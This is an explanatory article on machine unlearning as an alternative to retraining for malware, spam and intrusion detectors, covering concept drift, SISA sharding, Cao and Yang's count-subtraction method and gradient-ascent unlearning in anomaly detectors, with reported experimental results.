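# Machine unlearning of attributes in deployed models as an alternative to retraining when new threat patterns appear

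## Why deployed detectors need changing, and what unlearning can remove

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that chosen data, features or attributes no longer influence it, without retraining the model from scratch. Research on it grew out of privacy law. A record erased from a database may still influence every model trained on it. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives two further motives that matter more for security: outdated data lowers a model's accuracy, and attackers can plant poisoned data, meaning training examples designed to mislead the model. Both problems are common in software that detects malware, spam or network intrusions, because the people it is meant to catch keep changing what they do. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on corrected or newer data. Whether unlearning can replace retraining depends a good deal on what has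 gone wrong with the detector.

### A malware detector and its mistakes

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as Android apps into malicious and benign. It works from features, which are measured properties of each input. *Is It Overkill?*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, describes every app by a row of 20,000 ones and zeros, where a 1 means, for example, that the app contains a particular web address or calls a particular system function.

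The simplest detector gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features it finds in an app. Suppose sending premium-rate text messages counts +2, contacting a web address known from an older malware family counts +3, and containing a certain commercial software library, common in harmless apps, counts −2. Every app starts at −1, and the detector flags any app that totals above zero as malicious. An app that sends premium texts and has neither of the other features scores +1, so it is flagged. Real detectors have thousands of weights, and neural networks pass the features through several layers of weights. A network's representation of an input is the vector of internal values it computes for that input.

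The weights come from training data, which are apps that analysts have already labelled. Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. With a common choice of loss, the loss for a malicious app is about 0.1 if the model gives "malicious" a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gives 10%. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that measure how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats with the next few apps. Each step depends on all the steps before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, and the order of the data is partly random. In a model trained this way, nobody can look up how much of a weight came from one particular app and subtract it.

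A detector produces a false positive when it flags a benign app and a false negative when it lets a malicious one through. According to Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, even a fairly low rate of false positives leads users to ignore warnings, while a single false negative can result in an organisation losing its data. In *Auditable Machine Unlearning for Privacy-Compliant Ransomware Detection Using Multi-Shard SISA*, Ferdous, Islam and Islam (2026) trained a ransomware detector with rewards and penalties, deducting 2 points for a false negative and half a point for a false positive. An edit that removes some false positives but adds an equal number of false negatives can therefore make a detector much worse without changing its accuracy.

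### Concept drift and what retraining buys

Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the labels mean, that makes a trained model less accurate. Chen and colleagues measured it on about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021. A detector trained only on the first three months got steadily worse over the next 81. Retraining it every month on the latest three months kept its performance high.

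They also found that most of the drift came from changes in how malicious and benign apps used features the model already had. New features mattered less, although the total number of distinct features seen in the apps grew from about 100,000 after three months to 3.6 million by the end of 2021. With monthly retraining, a detector limited to the features chosen in early 2015 did as well as one that updated its feature list each time. This is mildly encouraging for unlearning, since it places the fault in existing weights, which an edit can reach. But both versions of the experiment repaired the detector by retraining it on fresh labelled apps, and neither tested whether removing something old would have been enough.

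*Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) compares three policies for keeping a classifier current. Mishra and Stamp took 23,380 samples from five families of Android malware, sorted each family by date and split it into batches of 50. Static training fits a model to the first batch and never updates it. Periodic retraining builds a new model for every batch. Drift-aware retraining builds one only when the data seem to have shifted. To detect a shift, Mishra and Stamp clustered the samples of neighbouring batches and computed the silhouette coefficient, which measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. They retrained when the coefficient changed by more than 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next. This test needs no labels, but retraining does.

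| Average accuracy in Mishra and Stamp | Static | Periodic | Drift-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 53.2% | 66.4% | 65.2% |
| Support vector machine | 75.5% | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 80.8% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 77.7% | 89.1% | 88.7% |

Drift-aware retraining used 256 training intervals, 39.5% fewer than the 423 that periodic retraining used. The reduction ranged from 31% for the family that triggered the alarm most often to 49% for the family that triggered it least.

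These figures come from classifiers that had to distinguish one malware family from another, not malware from benign software. Each new model was trained on the first half of a batch and tested on the second, which assumes that labels are available immediately. The study is therefore good evidence that drift reduces accuracy and that retraining can be selective, but weaker evidence of how much a deployed detector would gain. The accuracy of the static models sometimes recovered, and Mishra and Stamp suspect that attackers had recycled older variants. This matters for unlearning because a pattern that looks obsolete may come back.

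A follow-up from the same group, by Berruz Chungata and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They report 84.2% for the best static model on average and 96.7% for the best periodic one. Drift-aware retraining of the same type of model, a neural network, reached 94.8% with about 58% fewer models to train. They tuned the classifiers on the test data because they had too few samples to do otherwise, and they describe the results as an upper bound.

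### Where retraining gets hard

Retraining works, so the case for an alternative depends on how much effort retraining takes. The first objection in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) is that the operator must repeat the entire training process even to correct a handful of samples or a single feature. The ransomware detector of Ferdous and colleagues learns from 2,000 programs or fewer and trains in 34 seconds on an ordinary processor, so it doesn't need an alternative to retraining. The case is stronger for a large network or a detector that needs a correction every day.

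The delay in retraining a detector is often a bigger problem than the computing time. Drago, Lorusso and colleagues stress in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* that experts would have to label network traffic as it arrives, and that any method that detects drift from a rising error rate needs those labels too. Unlearning avoids some of this work because it can start before anyone has assembled a new training set, but somebody still has to establish which sample is poisoned or which feature is no longer informative.

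Some operators no longer hold the original data. Warnecke and colleagues mention privacy rules that limit how long a company may store it, and systems that learn from a stream of data and keep little of it. These operators cannot retrain on corrected data, so editing the model may be their only option. Some unlearning methods also need the old data, however, and would not help them.

### Four targets

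The most familiar target is a set of samples. For example, an attacker might slip doctored apps into a public collection used to train the detector. Once analysts find those apps, the operator wants to remove their influence, so they become the forget set. The remaining apps, whose influence should stay, are the retain set.

Removing an input feature, by contrast, keeps every app in the data but makes the detector ignore one measured property of all of them. In the example above, attackers might discover that the commercial library lowers an app's score and start bundling it with their malware. The operator would then want the detector to ignore the library, but would have no reason to discard the thousands of apps that contain it.

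When a label is wrong, the app and its features are still sound, but the app is in the wrong category. Warnecke and colleagues study an attack in which an adversary flips some of the labels in a set of training images. The malware equivalent is spyware labelled as benign. Correcting the label preserves whatever else the model can learn from the sample. An unlearning request may also cover a whole class, such as a malware family that analysts have decided was never a distinct family. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) reports that removing one class from an ordinary neural network meant retraining the entire model on the remaining data.

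Latent attributes are the hardest targets to locate. An attribute is any property that a model has learned to use or encode, and it is latent if it was never an input or a label but can be inferred from the model's representations. For example, if most of the malware in the training data came from one unofficial app store, a network could learn to recognize the store from a combination of harmless details, such as packaging habits, and treat it as evidence of malware. The network would then be more likely to miss malware from a reputable store. Because the data has no column for the store, there is nothing obvious to delete.

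### Forgetting an old pattern and learning a new one

In the earlier example of a detector with a handful of weights, malware that sends premium texts and carries the commercial library scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the detector passes it. Removing the library's influence raises the score to +1, and the detector flags it. (Retraining without the library would also shift the other weights slightly.) The detector now catches malware it used to miss, without training on new examples, because it no longer relies on a cue that attackers were exploiting.

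Obsolete patterns have the opposite effect. If the old malware address now belongs to a harmless company, an honest app that contacts it scores +2, a false positive. Without that weight, the app scores −1 and passes. Unlearning can also remove a weight that wrongly marks a behaviour as normal. If mislabelled spyware in the training data had given reading the contact list a weight of −1, spyware that reads contacts and sends premium texts would score zero and escape detection. Unlearning the mislabelled samples would remove that weight, so the spyware would score +1 and be detected.

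Suppose a new kind of malware attacks by reading the screens of other apps. No malware in the training data did this, so the feature has a weight of zero and the new malware scores −1. Its score stays at −1 whichever old pattern the operator removes.

Unlearning is limited by its standard aim, which, according to Wang and colleagues, is to match the model that retraining on the remaining data would produce. At best, then, an unlearned model reflects what can be learned from those data. If they contain evidence of the threat that false information was masking, unlearning can restore detection. Otherwise, the model needs new examples, and adding them is a separate step that requires its own resources and testing.

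Fine-tuning is the obvious way to take that step. The operator briefly trains the existing model further on new or corrected data. This takes little compute and can teach the model to recognise a new threat. But it weakens an old pattern only as far as the new data contradict it, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, the unintended loss of earlier knowledge during an update. Warnecke and colleagues include one pass of fine-tuning on corrected data in their comparisons, as a naive form of unlearning that sits between full retraining and specialised methods.

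An operator can also leave the model alone and add a rule, such as one that blocks every app containing a given address. A rule takes effect at once and anyone can read it. Drago and colleagues accept that such signature rules still work against known threats, but Mishra and Stamp note that fairly small changes to the malware tend to defeat them. The model also keeps the faulty weight, so it can still misjudge cases the rule does not cover.

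### Exact and approximate unlearning

Unlearning methods differ in how closely they match retraining, which is the standard. Exact unlearning gives the same model as retraining or, because training involves chance, the same distribution of models. Approximate unlearning comes close to the retrained model without matching it, usually by adjusting the weights directly. Two training runs on identical data can end with different weights, so comparing weights cannot prove whether a deleted sample affected the model. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore base the guarantee on the procedure, and count a model as clean if the way it was produced could not have let the deleted data in.

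Warnecke and colleagues set out three measures for testing an approximate unlearning method. Efficacy is how fully the method removes the target. Fidelity is how well the edited model still does its job, which they measure by loss and accuracy on held-out data. Efficiency is how much running time and how many gradient computations the edit saves compared with retraining. A method has to succeed on all three. Efficacy is the hardest to establish, because recoverable traces of the target, called residual information, can remain in a model's representations after they no longer appear in its outputs.

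### Sharding

The best-known exact method, which Bourtoule and colleagues call SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), prepares for deletion before training begins. It splits the training data into shards and trains one sub-model on each, with no exchange of information between them. The sub-models classify new inputs by majority vote. To remove a sample, the operator deletes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's sub-model. The others were not trained on the sample, so they need no change. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) therefore groups SISA with full retraining as exact and treats the other methods in its comparison as approximate.

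Slicing saves more time within each shard. The sub-model trains on one slice of the shard, then on two, then on three, and the operator saves a copy of the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then restart from the last copy saved before the deleted sample was used. For a single deletion with *S* shards and *R* slices, the best possible speed-up is (*R* + 1)*S*/2, or 510 for 20 shards of 50 slices. Slicing requires extra storage, and it does not suit decision trees, which have to be rebuilt whenever data are added. So a random forest, the most accurate classifier in Mishra and Stamp's comparison, could use shards but would gain nothing from slices.

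Measured speedups are far smaller than 510-fold because many deletion requests arrive, and they affect different shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number images 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder image task with 1,000 classes, processing 39 deletions was only 1.36 times faster. The share of images with the right answer among the model's top five guesses also dropped by 19.45 points, because each sub-model had too few examples per class to learn from. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points.

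Ferdous and colleagues applied the method to their ransomware detector. Retraining one shard took about 6 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for all the shards when there were 5 and 326 seconds when there were 20. The saving is much smaller when compared with the unsharded detector, which trains in 34 seconds. When deletions were spread over several shards, retraining typically took 20 to 30 seconds. Part of the speed also comes from shorter training, since a sub-model was first trained for 5,000 steps but retrained for only 2,000. This departs from the original procedure and so, strictly, is not exact unlearning.

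Sharding lowered the detector's F1 score even before any data was deleted. The score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed ransomware and false alarms, was 0.99 without sharding, 0.98 with 5 shards and 0.95 with 20. In the harshest test, with ten rounds of deletion at 10% spread across 20 shards, it fell to zero. Ferdous and colleagues attribute this to shards running out of samples.

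An operator also has to choose sharding in advance, so it does not help with a detector already running as a single model. Sharding is far better suited to removing a few bad samples, which may affect only one or two shards, than to removing a feature such as a common web address, which is likely to appear in all of them.

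## Malware and spam detectors that forget by subtracting counts (2015)

The term machine unlearning dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang proposed a fast way to remove chosen samples from a trained model in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Their motives were privacy and security. A detector trained on polluted data stays vulnerable until someone repairs it, and one of the detectors they studied took more than a day to retrain. Sharding, introduced four years later, shortens retraining, but for some kinds of model Cao and Yang's method avoids going back to the training data at all.

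### Storing sums instead of samples

If you know that 50 numbers add up to 600, you can remove the number 20 from their average by computing 580/49, without seeing the other 49 numbers. Cao and Yang's summation form extends this to whole models. A fixed set of functions *g*₁, …, *g*ₘ turns each training sample *x*, with its label *y*, into a few numbers. The operator stores the total of each function over all the samples, *G*ₖ = Σ *g*ₖ(*x*, *y*), and the learning algorithm builds the model from these totals alone. To forget a sample, the operator subtracts its *g*ₖ(*x*, *y*) from each total and runs the algorithm on the new totals. Retraining without the sample would produce the same totals and therefore the same model, so the unlearning is exact. The subtraction takes no longer with a million training samples than with a thousand.

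A naive Bayes classifier fits this form well because it needs only counts. It estimates how common each feature is among malicious and benign samples, then multiplies the estimates together under the naive assumption that the features occur independently. Suppose a detector has learned from 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign scripts, and 400 of the malicious ones contain a command that unpacks hidden code. The detector estimates the frequency of this feature in malware as 400/1,000, or 0.40. Analysts then discover that an attacker injected 100 of the malicious scripts, none of which contain the command. The operator subtracts 100 from the number of malicious scripts, while the number containing the command stays at 400, so the estimate rises to 400/900, or about 0.44.

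If 350 of the benign scripts also contain the command, the correction raises its frequency in malware from 1.14 to 1.27 times its frequency in benign scripts. Malicious scripts now make up slightly less of the data, which partly offsets the gain. But the ratios for separate features multiply, so for a script with three features like this one, the odds that it is malicious rise from about 1.5:1 to about 1.8:1.

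The operator needs the 100 injected scripts to know what to subtract, but not the other 1,900. This would suit companies that can't keep their training data, provided they saved the totals. The operator can separately add new labelled samples to the totals with as little computation, so this kind of detector can learn a new threat without full retraining.

### Forgetting can change which features the detector uses

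Many detectors choose their own features from a long list of candidates. Zozzle, which detects malicious JavaScript, scores every candidate with a chi-squared test. The score measures how strongly the presence of a feature is associated with malware. Zozzle keeps the features that score above 10.83, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence that the association is not due to chance. If *a* malicious scripts contain the feature and *b* do not, *c* benign scripts contain it and *d* do not, and *N* is the total number of scripts, the score is

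χ² = *N*(*ad* − *bc*)² / [(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

In the example above, the unpacking command scores 5.3 while the injected scripts are in the data (*a* = 400, *b* = 600, *c* = 350, *d* = 650), so a detector with Zozzle's threshold would reject it as a feature. Removing the injected scripts lowers *b* to 500 and raises the score to 17.7, and the detector would then accept it. An edit that only adjusted existing weights could not add the command, because a rejected feature has no weight. Cao and Yang therefore had Zozzle store the four counts for every feature, including those it had rejected.

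Unlearning can also remove a feature that entered the model only because of the attack. Naive Bayes estimates each feature separately, so deleting one feature's counts leaves the estimates for the others exactly as they would be after retraining. Removing a feature is much harder in a neural network or any other model that fits its weights jointly.

### Results on three detectors

Cao and Yang judged unlearning by completeness and timeliness. Completeness is the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned model and a retrained model give the same answer. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining. Matching answers count towards completeness even if both are wrong, so it measures how well the method forgets, not how good the detector is. They also reported detection rates, the share of malicious samples each system caught. They devised a new pollution attack for each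 of three detectors, then unlearned the polluted samples.

| | Zozzle | Social-network spam filter | PJScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | JavaScript | Facebook wall posts | PDF files |
| Pollution, relative to the training data | 10% | 1.75% | 28.2% |
| Detection rate before the attack | 93.1% | 99.1% | 81.5% |
| Detection rate after the attack | 37.8% | 17.6% | 46.2% |
| Detection rate after unlearning | 93.1% | 98.5% | 81.5% |
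| Completeness | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Time to retrain | 26 hours | 30 minutes | 157 milliseconds |
| Time to unlearn one sample | 987 milliseconds | 21.5 milliseconds | 156 milliseconds |

The Zozzle result is the most convincing. The original program was closed-source, so Cao and Yang used an independent re-implementation. They tested it on 142,350 malware samples from Huawei and on scripts from 10,000 popular websites. The attack added malicious scripts with distinctive but irrelevant features, which made the detector rely less on real signs of malware. After unlearning, the selected features and all the probabilities were the same as in a model trained on clean data. This is stronger evidence than matching answers on a test set, because a naive Bayes model contains nothing else that could retain a trace of the removed data. The false positive rate also returned to its original 0.5%.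 Adding unlearning to the detector took 21 lines of code.

The speed-up of about 95,000 times, however, applies to removing a single script. Cao and Yang found that unlearning time grows in proportion to the number of samples. An attack on the scale they tested would involve roughly 14,000 scripts, which would take almost four hours to unlearn at 987 milliseconds each, about seven times faster than retraining. Retraining was faster once the samples to forget exceeded 63% of the training data. Cao and Yang state that unlearning does not replace retraining and works better when the forget set is small.

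The spam filter groups similar posts into clusters and classifies the clusters with a decision tree. Its tree algorithm does not fit the summation form, so Cao and Yang replaced it with one that can update an existing tree one sample at a time. They then fed the polluted posts back in with the opposite labels. This approximate unlearning contradicts the bad samples instead of removing them. The resulting detection rate is 98.5%, compared with the original 99.1%, so the share of spam that gets through rises from 0.9% to 1.5%.

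The PJScan experiment shows no useful saving in time, because Cao and Yang had only 65 malicious PDFs and starting and stopping the program took longer than the learning. They trained on half of the files and tested on the other half. The set had no benign files, so the experiment also cannot show whether unlearning affected false positives. The paper's fourth system was LensKit, a recommender from which they removed film ratings to protect users' privacy.

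Parne, Puppaala and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation on Learning, Polluting, and Unlearning the Spam Emails*, later applied the same method to naive Bayes spam filters, with up to 33,701 messages. They subtracted the counts of polluted messages and selected the features again, and they report that this restored the filters faster than retraining did.

### Why the method gives little help with neural networks

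The totals Zozzle needs are fixed in advance, but many algorithms learn in rounds, and the totals they need in each round depend on the previous round's result. PJScan, for example, fits a sphere around the malicious training files and adjusts it until it stops changing. For such algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the forgotten sample's contribution from the final state and then continue training on the remaining data. PJScan needed 2.4 rounds on average to converge again, compared with 42 when retrained from scratch. The result is still exact, because the algorithm converges to the same result from any starting state.

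Cao and Yang count gradient descent among the algorithms this approach covers. Each step of gradient descent uses a sum over samples, but it also builds on the steps before it, so subtracting a deleted script's own contributions leaves its effects on later steps in place. Bourtoule and colleagues object that the resulting error can grow without limit unless training takes only a few steps, which rules out the deep networks they work with.

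The operator could instead continue training from the old weights without the deleted script, which in practice amounts to fine-tuning on the retain set. But training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, and which one it reaches may depend on the starting weights. Cao and Yang accept unlearning as complete if retraining from some permitted starting point could have produced the same model. Bourtoule and colleagues set a stricter standard for exact unlearning, and continuing from polluted weights is not guaranteed to meet it.

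More recent work returns to the summation form by unlearning only from a simpler model on top of a frozen network. In *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models*, Quan, Wu and Montana (2026) use a large pretrained network to turn each input into a representation *f*, which a linear classifier then uses to make the decision. The classifier's weights are *W* = (*S* + *γI*)⁻¹*G*, where *S* is the sum of *ff*ᵀ over all samples, *G* is the sum of *fy*ᵀ, *y* is a sample's label, *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* is a constant that keeps the weights small. Forgetting a sample means subtracting its two terms and solving for *W* again. On four image and text datasets, the result matched retraining to within about one part in a billion. The method cannot remove anything the pretrained network learned from the sample.

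A linear classifier may be too simple for some tasks. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, sort the representations into bins and store the sums and counts of a basic model's errors for each bin. They build the basic model from a random 0.5% of the data, and deleting one of those samples means rebuilding everything. On 13 datasets with 17 classes or fewer, deletion was on average 4 to 483 times faster than with five shards, even counting these rebuilds, and accuracy was at most 3.1 percentage points lower. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy was 15.6 points lower. A detector that only separates malicious from benign has two classes, so it would belong with the datasets that lost less accuracy. But these figures are for a version that deletes only a sample's label, which suits mislabelled spyware better than scripts an attacker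 injected, and deleting the input as well lowers accuracy further.

### Finding the samples to subtract

All these methods start from a list of samples to forget. Cao and Yang treat compiling it as a separate problem. They suggest that an operator might investigate a sudden drop in detection, or that an automated tool might re-examine each training sample. Neither is easy with a training set of 100,000 scripts, and later work on poisoned neural networks has the same difficulty.

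Cao and Yang returned to the problem with other co-authors in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced KARMA, a tool that uses a detector's mistakes to find training data to remove. Users report misclassified emails, and an administrator checks the reports. KARMA finds training emails that resemble the misclassified ones, removes a group of them from the model and tests whether the model now classifies the reported emails correctly. If accuracy improves, KARMA enlarges the group until the improvement stops. Most of the tests used SpamBayes, a naive Bayes spam filter, so unlearning each trial group took little computation.

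Across 95 simulated attacks, KARMA found between 98.0% and 99.97% of the polluted emails, and removing the emails it flagged brought the filter's accuracy back to within one percentage point of the original. It also flagged a median of 9.2% of the clean emails. In the original training set of 465,661 emails, that is more than 40,000 messages that an administrator would have to check or lose. The search typically took 6.21 times as long as training the filter, so when nobody knows which samples are bad, finding them can take longer than the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid.

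Cao and colleagues also tried skipping the search. They left the polluted emails in place and trained the filter further on the verified reports and some emails it had classified correctly. Accuracy stayed below 70% in five trials, compared with 92% to 95% for filters trained on clean data. There were too few correct examples to outweigh the polluted ones.

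## Anomaly detectors that unlearn a missed attack (2019)

Spam filters and malware classifiers learn from examples of both harmful and harmless behaviour, but many intrusion detectors learn only from normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. Researchers call these zero-positive detectors because their training data contain no attacks, which are the positive cases. Such a detector can catch new kinds of attack. In the earlier example of malware that reads other apps' screens, the classifier gave the new behaviour a weight of zero and let it pass. A zero-positive detector would flag it, unless the detector accepted too broad a range of behaviour as normal.

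When that range is too broad, the detector misses attacks. Retraining does little to help, because the training data can include only normal activity and so an analyst cannot add a missed attack to it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning*, proposed making the detector unlearn that the missed event is normal. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2018), in *Feedback Guided Anomaly Discovery via Online Optimization*, had already used analysts' feedback to update detectors built from decision trees. The 2019 method works on neural networks and other detectors that learn by gradient descent.

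### Nothing in the training data to delete

Du and colleagues tested two kinds of network. The first predicts the next item in a sequence, as in DeepLog, an earlier detector for system logs by Du and other co-authors. Each line in a log comes from a particular statement in a program's source code, and DeepLog gives each statement an identifier called a log key. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for sequences, then estimates the probability of each possible next key. After the keys C, A, B, C, it might give D a probability of 80% and A 20%. Any other key would fall below the detector's threshold, say 0.1%, and trigger an alert.

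The second kind, an autoencoder, compresses an input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. Both kinds have a loss *L*(*x*) that is low for familiar events. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the LSTM and the squared reconstruction error for the autoencoder. The detector flags an event when *L*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *τ*′.

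Suppose the training logs contain two sessions in which a user logs in remotely, runs something and exits, after which the processor load jumps. The user runs a program in one session and a game in the other. The network may learn to accept any activity between login and exit. It would then treat a session as normal if the user opened a notepad and the load jumped, although a notepad should not cause that jump and the real cause could be an attack that left no log entry.

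Unlike the data removed in most unlearning, the missed session was never in the training set. Unlearning is usually judged against a model retrained without the removed data, but here retraining would give back the same model. The operator wants to remove a generalisation, and there is no retrained model to compare the result with, so Du and colleagues judge success by counting errors. Their method is also partly learning, because the analyst supplies an example of the new attack, and a zero-positive detector that stops treating an event as normal starts to flag it.

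Some missed attacks do come from the training data. *X-WAD* (2026) reports on detectors that gave a near-zero anomaly score to part of a web request containing a well-known command for reading a server's password file. A search of the requests labelled normal also found attack patterns. In such a case, the operator can address the cause by removing those samples, whereas Du and colleagues' method would address only the attacks that analysts happened to notice.

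### Raising the loss on one event

Ordinary training updates the weights *θ* by the rule *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*x*), where the learning rate *η* sets the step size. Unlearning uses gradient ascent, which reverses the sign to *θ* ← *θ* + *η*∇*L*(*x*), so the loss on the missed attack rises. If *l* is +1 for a missed attack and −1 for a false positive, the rule *θ* ← *θ* + *ηl*∇*L*(*x*) covers both. For a false positive, this rule is ordinary training on a normal event, which Du and colleagues call relearning.

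Gradient ascent alone can ruin the detector. An event's loss cannot fall below zero, but it grows without limit as the probability the detector assigns to the event approaches zero. Suppose the detector is updated to minimise the summed loss of nine normal events minus the loss of one missed attack. Raising the attack's loss from 10 to 200 lowers the total by 190, which more than offsets a rise of 20 in the loss of every normal event, yet the detector may now flag all ten events. Du and colleagues call this problem exploding loss.

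Their first remedy is a bound. Instead of maximising the attack's loss, the update minimises

ReLU(BND − *l*·*L*(*x*)),

where BND is a constant and ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. With a bound of 10, a missed attack whose loss is 3 contributes 7. The contribution reaches zero when the loss reaches 10, and nothing is gained by raising it further. For a false positive the expression becomes BND + *L*(*x*), which falls as the loss falls, as in normal training. Setting the bound exactly at the detection threshold does not work well, because the update may stop just short of it and leave the attack undetected. Du and colleagues recommend about twice the threshold.

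As a second remedy, Du and colleagues cut the learning rate to about 1% of the one used in training. In ordinary training, the gradient shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, so the steps get smaller. When the loss is rising, the gradient can grow, and a single large step can overshoot the bound. Du and colleagues also check the loss after every step and stop once it passes the bound.

A long series of small updates can still cause catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, Du and colleagues add a penalty for moving the weights:

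(*λ*/2) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ*)².

Here *θ*ᵢ* is the value of weight *i* before the update, and *λ* sets the penalty's overall strength. The factor *w*ᵢ measures how strongly the detector's loss on a small memory set depends on that weight. It is the average, over the events in the set, of the squared slope (∂*L*(*x*)/∂*θ*ᵢ)². If the slope is 2 for one weight and 0.1 for another on every remembered event, their factors are 4 and 0.01, so the penalty for changing the first weight is 400 times as large as for changing the second by the same amount. The update therefore mainly changes weights that have little effect on the loss for the remembered events.

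The memory set contains a random sample of normal data held out from training, along with every event analysts have labelled since. So an operator needs to keep some old data, but far less than full retraining would require.

### Results on logs, web traffic and card payments

Du and colleagues simulated a detector in use. They fed it the test data in order, assumed an expert reported every mistake immediately, and updated the model after each report. Each error still counted after the model learned from it, so these totals measure performance on events the detector had not yet seen.

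The largest test used logs from 203 Amazon servers running Hadoop, software that spreads storage and computation over many machines. The detector, an LSTM called DeepLog, learned from 4,855 normal sessions and was tested on 553,366 normal sessions and 16,838 anomalous ones. The anomalies were faults such as failed writes, not attacks. The other tests used another LSTM on measurements of traffic to Yahoo's services and an autoencoder on European card payments.

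| Test data | Threshold | False positives, without → with updates | Missed anomalies, without → with updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadoop logs | 10⁻⁵ | 877 → 217 | 922 → 216 |
| Hadoop logs | 10⁻⁴ | 1,268 → 362 | 575 → 151 |
| Hadoop logs | 10⁻³ | 2,692 → 610 | 430 → 122 |
| Yahoo traffic | 0.1 | 538 → 200 | 5 → 7 |
| Yahoo traffic | 0.2 | 180 → 111 | 9 → 8 |
| Yahoo traffic | 0.3 | 63 → 43 | 10 → 8 |
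| Card payments | 0.3 | 56,800 → 71 | 1 → 20 |
| Card payments | 0.6 | 1 → 27 | 96 → 20 |
| Card payments | 1 | 1 → 32 | 98 → 20 |

(The Hadoop thresholds are probabilities, so a higher one produces more alerts. The others are error sizes, so a higher one produces fewer.)

On the Hadoop logs, both kinds of error fell by about three quarters or more at the strictest threshold, and the share of anomalous sessions the detector caught rose from 94.5% to 98.7%. The Yahoo data contained only 13 anomalies, too few to measure missed anomalies reliably. Du and colleagues attribute the weak result on that data to differences among the anomalies. Some were upward trends and others downward, so unlearning one barely affected the others. Similarly, unlearning a missed attack helps the detector catch later attacks that resemble it, but an attack using completely different methods would have to be noticed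 and reported separately.

The card data contained 387 frauds among about 228,000 payments. At the two higher thresholds, the updated detector caught 76 and 78 more frauds but also produced 26 and 31 more false positives. At the lowest threshold, the original detector had flagged a quarter of all honest payments, which no bank could tolerate, and nearly all the improvement came from relearning those false positives.

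Du and colleagues also compared their method with clustering on a set of banknote images. They list 610 false positives for one clustering method on a test set with only 586 genuine notes, so the comparison deserves little weight.

### Unlearning alone multiplies false alarms

The streaming results come from using unlearning and relearning together. Du and colleagues also ran each separately on the Hadoop logs, which shows how much the detector depends on both. The next table gives the errors with unlearning alone, at a threshold of 10⁻⁴. The original training used a learning rate of 0.1.

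| Learning rate for unlearning | False positives | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1,268 | 575 |
| 0.0002 | 3,061 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 3,427 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 449,525 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 552,654 | 1 |

At the training rate, the detector missed only one anomaly but flagged 99.9% of normal sessions, which made it useless. At a tenth of that rate, it still flagged 81% of normal sessions. Adam and RMSProp, two training methods that adjust the step size automatically, did not prevent the failure. With their usual training rate of 0.001, both also produced 552,654 false positives.

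At the recommended 1% of the training rate, unlearning removed 570 misses and added 2,159 false positives. If a miss counts four times as much as a false positive, as in the scoring of Ferdous and colleagues' ransomware detector, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out. Du and colleagues defend the trade by arguing that an administrator can check a false alarm and feed it back into the model, whereas a missed attack may go unnoticed until it leads to something worse. Their argument is reasonable as long as the administrator can keep up with the alarms.

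Relearning alone has the opposite effect. At a threshold of 10⁻³ and a learning rate of 0.0001, it cut false positives from 2,692 to 249 but raised missed anomalies from 430 to 1,951. Each newly accepted normal event made the detector more likely to accept anomalies that resembled it. The drop in both kinds of error in the streaming test therefore depends on steady reports of both.

The results are similarly sensitive to the bound. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵ and without relearning, a bound of 5 left 1,049 misses, more than the original detector's 922. A bound of 10 left 8 misses and 2,593 false positives. Raising it to 15 removed the last misses but produced 39,828 false positives. An operator would have to tune the bound on known anomalies, which may be scarce for a new detector.

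The penalty made the most difference in preserving what the detector had already learned. Du and colleagues ran the detector on the 4,855 normal sessions it was trained on. At a threshold of 10⁻⁴, it flagged 4 of them before any updates, 3,026 after updates without the penalty, and 37 after updates with it. Giving each weight its own factor in the penalty also helped. In a test at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the detector still missed 782 anomalies when the penalty treated all weights equally, and 32 when it used separate factors.

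The tests of the memory set are encouraging for operators who no longer hold old data, because the new labels contributed more than the held-out normal data. When the detector was updated with only the events that analysts had labelled during use, it made 331 false positives and missed 149 anomalies. With only the held-out data, it made 378 false positives and missed 732 anomalies. With both, it made 157 false positives and missed 32 anomalies.

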